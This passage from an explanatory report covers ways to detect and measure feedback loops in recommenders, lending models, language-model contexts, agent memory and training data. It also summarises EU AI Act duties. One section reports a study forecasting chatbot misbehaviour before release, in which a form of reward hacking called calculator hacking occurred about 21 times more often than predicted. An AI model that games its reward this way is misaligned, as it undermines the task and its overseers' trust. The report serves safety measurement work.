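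Training each version only on its own group's data avoids the bias that comes from sharing logs, but leaves each model with less data. *BAFF* (2026) describes this trade-off in advertising auctions. A small test group has the least data, so its model may perform badly because of a shortage that would disappear at full scale.

A stricter design divides the items too. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023), for example, 5 per cent of users get recommendations from their own 5 per cent of the content. In *The Price of Isolation* (2026), Shen, Li and colleagues measured the effect of such a design at Snap by running it with no change to the algorithm. When they cut the share of creators assigned to a group of 10 per cent of viewers from 70 to 10 per cent, time spent viewing new content from unfamiliar creators fell by 12.3 per cent. In a group with 2 per cent of viewers and creators, it fell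 by 29.8 per cent. Effects on the whole feed were about ten times smaller. An operator who did not know this might blame a new algorithm for a drop caused by the test itself.

Pinterest decided against the design. Gudmundsson and colleagues write that dividing every kind of content across its home feed, related items and search would cost too much. Testing with a fraction of the content also would not show how users behave with all of it, and the loss of engagement would limit how many tests could run at once.

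#### Switching the system off

In a switchback experiment, everyone gets the system in some periods and nobody gets it in others, with the order chosen at random. Because there is only one group at a time, users in different groups cannot interfere with each other, but what happens in one period can still affect a later one. Li and colleagues give the example of a customer who sees a product under one algorithm and buys it after the platform has switched to the other.

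Operators usually discard the first part of each period to let earlier effects fade. They have to decide how long that takes, and *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) notes that its main test is valid only if they get this right. This is a problem when looking for a loop, because a strong loop's effects last. At a gain of 0.9 per week, nearly half of a disturbance remains after seven weeks.

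Switchbacks also produce few independent comparisons, however many users a platform has. If an operator turns a system off in three weeks out of six, there are only 20 ways to choose those weeks, so even the most striking result has a one in 20 chance of arising from the choice of weeks alone.

Switching a system off in some regions but not others allows more comparisons at once, but people, content and training data cross borders, as in the country test. Some systems, such as fraud detection, are too dangerous to switch off in any region.

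#### Random exploration

An operator can leave the system on but choose a small share of its outputs at random. A recommender, for example, might fill one place in the feed with a random video. Because chance decides who sees the video, the operator can check whether seeing it changes a user's later recommendations. This method is like the noise test but makes much larger changes, so it is easier to detect an effect on items the system would otherwise never show.

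Exploration may reduce engagement only slightly. *Online Matching* (2023) describes a large video recommender that explored a pool of around 10 million new videos, with each tenth of the pool going to 6 per cent of users. Overall engagement fell by 0.05 per cent. However, the exploration was not purely random, and random choices would probably be less popular. In medicine or lending, a random decision could do serious harm.

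Exploration also changes the system it measures. If a random viewing helps a good video become popular, the model may also recommend it to people outside the experiment. Comparing users with and without the random viewing would then underestimate the effect.

#### Inference from logs alone

An operator already has old records, but they may not be enough to show whether a loop exists. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) proved in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* that logs are in general not enough to determine a prediction's effect on an outcome if the model always gives the same prediction for the same features.

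Suppose a model's prediction is always twice a feature x, and the outcome is always 5x. The feature might have an effect of 5 per unit and the prediction no effect, or the feature might have an effect of 1 per unit and the prediction an effect of 2 per unit. Both explanations fit every record perfectly, but they imply different outcomes under a new model.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which logs can separate the two effects.

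- *The predictions contain randomness.* Similar people then received different predictions, so the operator can compare them. Some organisations already add noise to protect privacy.
- *The model is more complicated than the world.* If the prediction follows a curve while the feature's own effect is a straight line, any curve in the outcomes must come from the prediction. The operator has to assume that the feature's effect really is that simple.
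- *The predictions fall into classes.* If a lender approves everyone who scores 600 or more, applicants at 599 and 601 are nearly identical except for the decision. A sudden difference in their outcomes is probably its effect. Without further assumptions, this says little about people far from the threshold.

All three require the operator to have stored the predictions, which many datasets leave out. They also assume that predictions do not change people's features and that one person's prediction does not affect another's outcome. The researchers tested the approach on census data with simulated effects, not on a real loop. Even a clear effect of predictions on outcomes is not enough to show a loop, because the changed outcomes must also return as input.

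*Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2017) goes further and tries to recover people's original ratings from those they gave under a recommender's influence. It reports that its score could identify items in real ratings data that a recommender had influenced. But the user must supply a number that governs the feedback, so the results depend partly on what the user assumes about the loop.

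### Tests for language models

An operator can test a language model for a loop through the context by taking a real history, changing some of the model's earlier outputs, and comparing what the model writes after each version. Sinha and colleagues did this with the running sum, which let them separate the effect of errors from the effect of length.

A fair comparison needs a control edit, because any replacement may change the model's output just by changing the wording. For example, one version of the history might replace a correct answer with a wrong one, and another might replace it with a reworded correct one. The operator should also sample several continuations of each version, since a model's outputs vary by chance. The same approach works for external memory, where the operator can add or remove a record for a random half of tasks.

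#### Provenance marks

Text is harder to trace once it leaves the system. A provenance mark identifies where a text came from. It can be a label in the file's metadata, which is easily lost when someone copies the words, or a statistical watermark in the wording.

One common type of watermark uses a secret key to split the possible next tokens into two halves, with a new split at each step. The model slightly favours one half. In text from any other source, about 50 per cent of tokens fall in the favoured half. A count of 240 out of 400 is four standard deviations above the expected 200 and would almost never happen by chance. Short passages are much harder to identify, and heavy rewording or translation can remove the watermark.

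An operator that watermarks its chatbot's answers could check for that watermark in the pages its search tool fetches. This would measure how often the chatbot reads pages based on its own answers, a measurement still missing from the live web. Finding the watermark would show that the chatbot's text returns to it, but not that the text affects its answers. To measure that effect, the operator could replace the marked pages with other pages for a random half of questions and compare the answers between the two halves.

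#### Following an output into training

Developers can label each model-written example when they add it to their training data, then count how many came from earlier models. This is more reliable than searching for suspicious words, as OpenAI did with "goblin". But a count can't show how much those examples affect the next model. The most direct test is to train two copies of that model, one with the model-written examples and one with human-written replacements. This is expensive for a large model, so a developer might use smaller models and hope the result carries over.

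A test that needs fewer resources also uses the idea of random noise. The developer invents 100 harmless phrases and randomly chooses 50 to insert into model outputs that might later enter the training data. If the next model uses those 50 more often than the other 50, the earlier model's text has influenced it. The phrases need to be unrelated, because a habit can spread beyond the context in which it began. If inserting the 50 phrases also made the other 50 more likely, the difference between the two groups would understate the loop's effect.

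### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and must address any such loops with appropriate mitigation measures. The article does not prescribe a test or set a maximum gain.

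These duties do not apply yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *The National Law Review*, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as toys.

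The rule covers systems that "continue to learn", so it clearly applies to a lender whose credit model keeps updating itself on its own borrowers' repayments. It may not apply to a lender whose model never changes, even if that model uses credit histories that its earlier decisions have altered, which could create an equally strong loop.

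## How can an operator tell an amplifying loop from a stabilising one?

In a simple loop, the sign of the gain shows whether the loop is amplifying or stabilising, and changes grow from round to round if the gain is above 1 or below −1. A noise test can estimate the gain, but the margin of error may be too wide to show whether the loop will settle.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the remaining spread of the predictions is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, as in the earlier example. The formula from Wager and colleagues then gives a standard error of 10/√n for the estimated gain, where n is the number of cases. An operator needs 10,000 cases to put a gain of 0.2 two standard errors above zero, and 160,000 to put a gain of 0.95 two standard errors below 1. If the true gain is 0.95, a test with 160,000 cases would still rule out a gain of 1 only about half the time,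 because half of the estimates would come out above 0.95. With 360,000 cases, it would do so about 84 per cent of the time.

A precise estimate of the gain matters more near 1 than near 0. Raising the gain from 0 to 0.05 increases the final effect of a lasting push by only about 5 per cent, but raising it from 0.95 to 1 prevents the output from ever settling.

### Following one push over several rounds

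A one-round test misses effects that return in later rounds. To detect them, the operator can add noise once, record it, and regress the outputs of each subsequent round against it. In a simple loop, a slope of g in round 1 becomes g² in round 2 and g³ in round 3. Slopes that keep the same sign indicate an amplifying loop, which settles if they shrink and runs away if they grow. If the sign alternates, the loop counteracts each change, but it settles only if the slopes shrink in size.

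A short test can miss a runaway loop if the feedback is delayed. Suppose clicks feed 30 per cent of any change in a page's score back into the score in the next round. In a second version of the system, retraining also feeds back another 90 per cent three rounds later. The table shows how much of a one-time change of 1 remains.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
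| Clicks only | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Clicks and retraining | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.91 | 1.07 |

The systems look identical after two rounds, but the two gains in the second system add up to 1.2, so its output keeps growing, slowly and unevenly. When all the gains are positive and their total is above 1, the loop is a runaway one, whatever the delays.

The sleep-reminder experiment shows the same problem in a live system. In the week after the campaign, the increase in late-night use fell to 6.9 per cent, about half its level during the campaign. An operator who stopped measuring then might have inferred a gain of 0.5 per week, which predicts that the increase would shrink to about 0.05 per cent after eight weeks, but it was still 3.6 per cent. Much of the early drop probably came from the end of the boost itself, and the remaining increase faded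 by only about 9 per cent a week.

The platform did not tell Luo and colleagues how large the boost was, so they could not have calculated the effect per unit of boost. Calculating the rate of decay in later weeks does not require knowing the boost's size.

Following cases for longer can also make the estimate more precise. After 20 rounds, a single push shrinks to 36 per cent of its original size at a gain of 0.95, but stays at full size at a gain of 1. If outside disturbances are independent from round to round, distinguishing the two gains would take about 20,000 cases instead of 160,000. If the operator applies the same push to each case in every round, fewer than 200 would be enough, but the total push is no longer small. At a gain of 1, a repeated push of 0.1 adds up to 2 after 20 rounds, which in log-odds units moves a prediction from 50 to 88 per cent.

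The timing of the pushes affects the result. At a gain of 0.9, a loop magnifies a lasting push tenfold but roughly halves a push that reverses direction every round. An operator who alternates between two settings may therefore see little effect from a loop that strongly amplifies lasting changes. Measuring too rarely is also misleading. At a gain of −0.9, measurements taken every second round are 0.81, 0.66 and so on, which looks like the pattern from an amplifying loop.

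### Growth that has reached its limit

An amplifying loop can look harmless once it has reached its limit. If a page is already at the top of the results, raising its score further brings no extra clicks, so a noise test on that page would show a gain near zero. The same test on a page halfway up the results might show a gain above 1. The operator should therefore include new or mid-ranked items in the test, since they can still rise.

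According to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), designers of signal amplifiers deliberately use saturation to stabilise positive feedback.

### When random variation looks like a stabilising force

Extreme measurements tend to be followed by more ordinary ones even when nothing pulls the system back, an effect called regression to the mean. Suppose a chatbot's error score varies at random around 10, independently on each turn. After a score of 14, the next will be 4 lower on average, and after a score of 7, it will be 3 higher. Regressing the change in score on the current score would give a slope of −1 and an apparent equilibrium at 10.

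This is a problem for Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, who argue that language models drift towards an equilibrium in long conversations. In one task, models repeatedly rewrote a passage as three formal bullet points while new instructions asked for a more casual style. At each turn, the researchers measured how far a model's next-token probabilities diverged from those of GPT-4.1. They then fitted

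change in divergence = a + b × current divergence

and treated a negative b as evidence of a restoring force, with an equilibrium at −a/b. In the round-by-round model, b is g − 1, so a slope of −1 means a gain of zero. Pure random variation would produce that slope and explain half of the variation in the changes.

| Model | Slope b | Implied gain | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.96 | 0.04 | 49% |
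| GPT-4.1, with reminders | −1.25 | −0.25 | 63% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.05 | −0.05 | 49% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with reminders | −1.01 | −0.01 | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.43 | −0.43 | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with reminders | −2.44 | −1.44 | 54% |

Two of the three results without reminders are almost exactly what random variation would produce. The slope in the last row would mean growing swings rather than an equilibrium, but it may be far off because an eight-turn conversation contains only seven changes.

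The divergence stayed within a limited range, which is evidence against rapid runaway drift over eight turns. In a separate test with simulated shoppers and airline customers, reminders of the goal lowered average divergence by 6 to 12 per cent. In the rewriting task, however, the estimated equilibrium for Llama-3.1-70B rose from 14.8 to 15.7 with reminders, even though the paper describes a consistent downward shift.

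Random pushes avoid this trap because chance, rather than an extreme score, decides which cases get them. An operator who sends a reminder only after a bad turn will usually see an improvement even if reminders don't work, because unusually bad turns tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. Withholding the reminder after a random half of bad turns would show how much of the improvement the reminder caused.

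### Tipping points

A small test measures the gain only near the system's current state. Let x be a page's undeserved lead over its rivals, in thousands of clicks a day, and suppose that

x(t+1) = 3x²/(1 + x²)

A page's small lead in clicks soon fades because the page stays far down the results. A larger lead gets the page featured, which brings more clicks until no new readers are left.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
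|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead starts at 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lead starts at 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 1.16 | 1.72 | 2.24 | 2.50 |

The loop has stable equilibria at 0 and 2.618 and an unstable one at 0.382. A lead that starts below 0.382 shrinks to 0, and one that starts above it moves towards 2.618.

An operator who tests only small pushes near 0 will see no danger, because a push of 0.1 shrinks to 0.03 and then to 0.003. If the operator tested 50,000 pages with noise that has a standard deviation of 0.1, about three would pass the tipping point by chance. Those three would climb to 2.618 over several rounds, but the average would hardly change, so it is worth checking the largest responses individually.

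After a page has reached the upper equilibrium, a small test there also gives a reassuring gain of about 0.25. To reverse the change, the operator would have to remove more than 2.236 of the lead at once, since removing the original push would have no effect.

Tests at several starting levels can give some warning. At a lead of 0.3, the gain is already about 1.5, so a small difference between two pages grows in the next round even though both leads are shrinking. The operator can also try larger pushes on a small, separate group, if a bad result there would be easy to reverse.

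The inaction zone that Luo and colleagues propose would create a similar blind spot, because only a strong enough push would have a lasting effect on a user's feed.

### Where errors in an agent's memory settle

An agent's memory can improve or get worse as the agent updates it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bilevel Coordinated Reflection*, describe this with an error between 0 and 1, which measures how far the agent falls short of its best possible performance. In the simplest version of their model,

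next error = (1 − γ) × current error + ν

where γ is the share of the current error that an update corrects on average, and ν is the new error that it adds. This is the round-by-round model with a gain of 1 − γ and a lasting push of ν, so the error settles at ν/γ.

Suppose each update corrects 20 per cent of the existing error and adds 0.06 of new error. The error then settles at 0.3. It falls from 0.8 to 0.70 and then 0.62 in a memory that starts above that level, but rises from 0.1 to 0.14 and then 0.17 in one that starts below it. The same update process can therefore look like learning in one agent and decay in another.

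An operator can estimate the settling level by scoring the memory on a fixed set of tasks after each update, then regressing each error on the previous one. In the example, the slope is 0.8 and the intercept is 0.06, so the level is 0.06/(1 − 0.8), or 0.3.

Noisy scores pull the slope towards zero through regression to the mean. If the error has already settled, the estimated level is still about right, but the memory will seem to recover from errors faster than it does. If the error is still falling, the estimated level will be too close to the average so far. Scoring each version on more tasks reduces both problems.

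#### Checking updates before storing them

Chen and colleagues compared several ways of deciding which updates to store, using simulated games in which software could measure the agents' performance exactly.

| What the agents stored | Harmful updates stored | Helpful updates stored | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | none | 0.65 |
| Every update | 100% | 100% | 0.42 |
| Updates that passed a check of the text alone | 34.5% | 72.8% | 0.28 |
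| Updates that passed a check against the game | 6.2% | 85.4% | 0.14 |

Even unchecked updates left the agents better off than no updates, so these errors were not growing without limit. Checking updates against the game reduced the final error by two-thirds compared with storing everything. But the paper's main text gives no fitted slope or intercept for unchecked updates, so it is unclear whether the error had settled at 0.42.

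Chen and colleagues also proved that a judge that reads only the agents' text cannot always help. Suppose an agent writes a note that the left-hand counter is faster, which is true in one kitchen and false in another, and the agents' text is the same in both. The judge has to treat the note the same way in both kitchens, so it cannot reduce the error in both. This result does not apply when the text itself contains the evidence, as a complete mathematical proof does.

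A check against the environment can also be wrong when results vary by chance from trial to trial. Under these conditions, judging an update on a single trial let through 28.4 per cent of the changes that made the memory worse. Using five trials lowered this to 6.8 per cent.

Scores can also go out of date. In one game, the best choice changed halfway through. Agents that re-scored their existing memory before judging an update switched to the new best choice in 2.5 rounds on average, compared with 7.8 rounds for agents that relied on the old score.

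On SWE-bench, a set of 500 real software problems, the system solved 72.2 per cent with checked updates and 58.4 per cent when it stored everything. The project's own tests served as the check and also decided the final score, so the gain may be smaller on tasks without such a reliable check.

### Running the loop before release

Developers can test for a feedback loop by running the model in a simulated environment for many rounds. Each decision changes the environment, which then supplies the next input. Testing on a fixed dataset cannot reveal a loop, because the data do not respond to the model.

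*FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) uses simulation to look for unfairness that develops over time. The developer provides a model, a decision rule, a dataset and a rule for how people's data change after each decision. In the paper's lending example, repaying a loan raises a person's credit score and defaulting lowers it. The software simulates each combination of settings many times, then ranks the settings by their effect on fairness.

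In a policing example with 105 combinations of settings, a measure of uneven patrols between districts rose from 0.7 to 21.5 per cent on average. The share of crimes that police discovered outside the predicted hot spots explained 69 per cent of the variation in this increase, while the share discovered inside the hot spots explained only 5 per cent.

These rankings depend on the ranges the researchers chose. They varied the discovery rate from 20 to 50 per cent outside the hot spots but only from 80 to 100 per cent inside them, and a wider range inside would have made the inside rate look more important. She et al. argue that the simulated environment does not have to be accurate, because the aim is to find which assumptions matter. This is a sensible use of the method because it can help a police force decide what to measure first, but it does not predict how unfair a real system will become.

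The choice of measure matters too. In the lending example, a policy that maximised the bank's profit did better on long-term fairness than one designed to give both groups equal opportunity. But the measure was the increase in unfairness from the start, so a policy that began unfair might do well by not getting much worse.

#### Comparing copies from the same state

A simulation also allows a comparison that is rarely possible in a live system.

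1. Save the complete state of the system, including its memory, files and conversation history.
2. Start many pairs of copies from that state. In half of the pairs, change one thing in one copy, such as a single stored lesson.
3. Run all the copies for many rounds and measure how far apart each pair moves.
4. Compare the changed pairs with the unchanged ones, which drift apart only because of random sampling.

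If the changed pairs grow steadily further apart than the unchanged ones, the loop is amplifying the change. If the extra distance disappears, the system has recovered from the change.

An operator cannot tell an amplifying loop from a stabilising one by watching a single copy alone. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) repeatedly fed a model's output back to it with the same instruction. The meaning settled into a stable region when the instruction was to paraphrase the text, but no stable region appeared when it was to negate the text. Tacheny also defines a third pattern, in which the output cycles between several regions, but did not observe it.

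A loop's output can settle even if the loop does not correct changes. If a model repeatedly paraphrases one text about whales and another about taxes, both may stop changing, but the difference between them remains, as it would with a gain of 1.

#### Hidden loops and falling error

Simulations can also show how a hidden loop affects the figures developers usually monitor. In *Hidden Feedback Loops in Machine Learning Systems*, Khritankov (2021) simulated a website that predicts house prices and influences the prices it later learns from. The paper identifies conditions sufficient for a loop to arise, but describes its model as preliminary.

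*A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) simulates a model that is repeatedly retrained on data in which values based on its own predictions replace some of the true values. The loop depends on two settings, the share of values replaced and how widely the new values vary around the predictions.

When the new values replaced all the true ones and matched the predictions exactly, the model's measured error shrank towards zero. When their variance was three times that of the model's recent errors, the error kept growing. When they replaced only a tenth of the true values and varied about as much as the errors, the error stayed roughly constant.

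The shrinking error is the most misleading of these results. If every seller asks exactly the predicted price, the website looks perfectly accurate even if its predictions no longer depend much on the houses themselves. A sudden improvement in accuracy after release can therefore be a warning sign.

The experiments used two artificial datasets, and the growing error follows almost directly from the rule that tripled the variance. The results show that the theory matches the simulation, but not how people respond to a real price website.

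### Have such simulations been checked against live systems?

Most of these simulations have not been compared with live results. A few studies have made this comparison, but they test only parts of a loop. Barlacchi and colleagues acknowledge that simulations rest on assumptions that may not hold outside the simulation, and that modelling choices strongly affect the results.

Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *UserArena*, tested simulated shoppers using records of 64,729 sessions on a large Asian shopping platform. They distinguish two kinds of test. In a replay, the simulated shopper sees the real situation at every step and predicts the next action, so its mistakes cannot build up. In a rollout, its own actions determine what it sees next, so it may drift away from real behaviour even if it does well in a replay.

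The researchers also used the simulated shoppers to compare two recommendation policies that the platform had already tested on real customers. The best simulator, trained with the researchers' own method, reproduced 71 per cent of the real difference between the policies. The other simulators' estimates ranged from almost zero to 2.15 times the real difference. This check is useful, but it covers only one live experiment. It also tests only the shoppers' side of the loop, because the simulated feed came from recorded pages and did not learn from what the shoppers did.

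Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues (2024), in *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems*, report better results at Google and YouTube. They simulated users to test different ways of asking people about their tastes, and found that the simulation reliably predicted how new algorithms performed on key measures in live use. However, this does not show that the simulation can predict a loop's gain.

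OpenAI has compared simulated forecasts of chatbot behaviour with what happened after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They used the results to predict how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur.

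Across three releases, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue. The largest error was for a form of reward hacking that OpenAI calls calculator hacking. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

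This method does not close the loop, because the simulation ends after one reply. The user never responds to the new model, and the new model never receives its own earlier answers as input. Williams and colleagues say that simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts in early tests.

They also had GPT-5.4 reply to conversations that users had begun with GPT-5.2 and to others begun with GPT-5.4 itself. Misbehaviour rates differed between the two sets by at most a factor of about 2.5. Part of that difference could come from the model reading its own earlier replies, and part from changes in what users asked. Most of the larger forecasting errors came from imperfect copies of parts of the live environment, such as its tools.

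### What to track for each route

An operator should measure at least once per round, for several rounds. In a randomised comparison, a gap between the groups that outlasts the original intervention suggests an amplifying loop. A growing gap suggests a runaway loop, and a gap that reverses suggests a stabilising one. Accuracy alone is a poor measure, especially for web search, where it can hold steady while AI-written pages replace the original sources.

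The table suggests a starting point for each route by which output returns. The intervals are rough and should follow the system's actual delays.

| Route | What to track | Interval | Comparison group | Sign of amplification | Likeliest false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | new errors after an edited answer | every turn | same history with a correct answer reworded | the edited version keeps making more errors | accuracy falls because the context is longer |
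| People's behaviour | use and choices after a temporary boost | weekly, for at least eight weeks | random users without the boost | the difference outlasts the boost | habit keeps the difference going without the algorithm |
| External memory | errors on fixed tasks, and the return of deleted lessons | every few updates | a copy that never had the lesson | the lesson returns more often than in the copy | similar tasks lead both agents to the same lesson |
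| The web | share of fetched pages with the system's watermark, and variety of answers | monthly | same questions with marked pages replaced | answers are more alike when marked pages are present | sources agree because the facts are clear |
| Recorded outcomes | average predictions and outcomes | each time outcomes arrive | a holdout that the model does not influence | predictions for the two groups move apart | a recession or epidemic changes both groups |
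| Training data | frequency of a habit or bias in outputs | every new version | a copy trained without model-written examples | the habit grows faster than in the copy | a reward pushes every version the same way |
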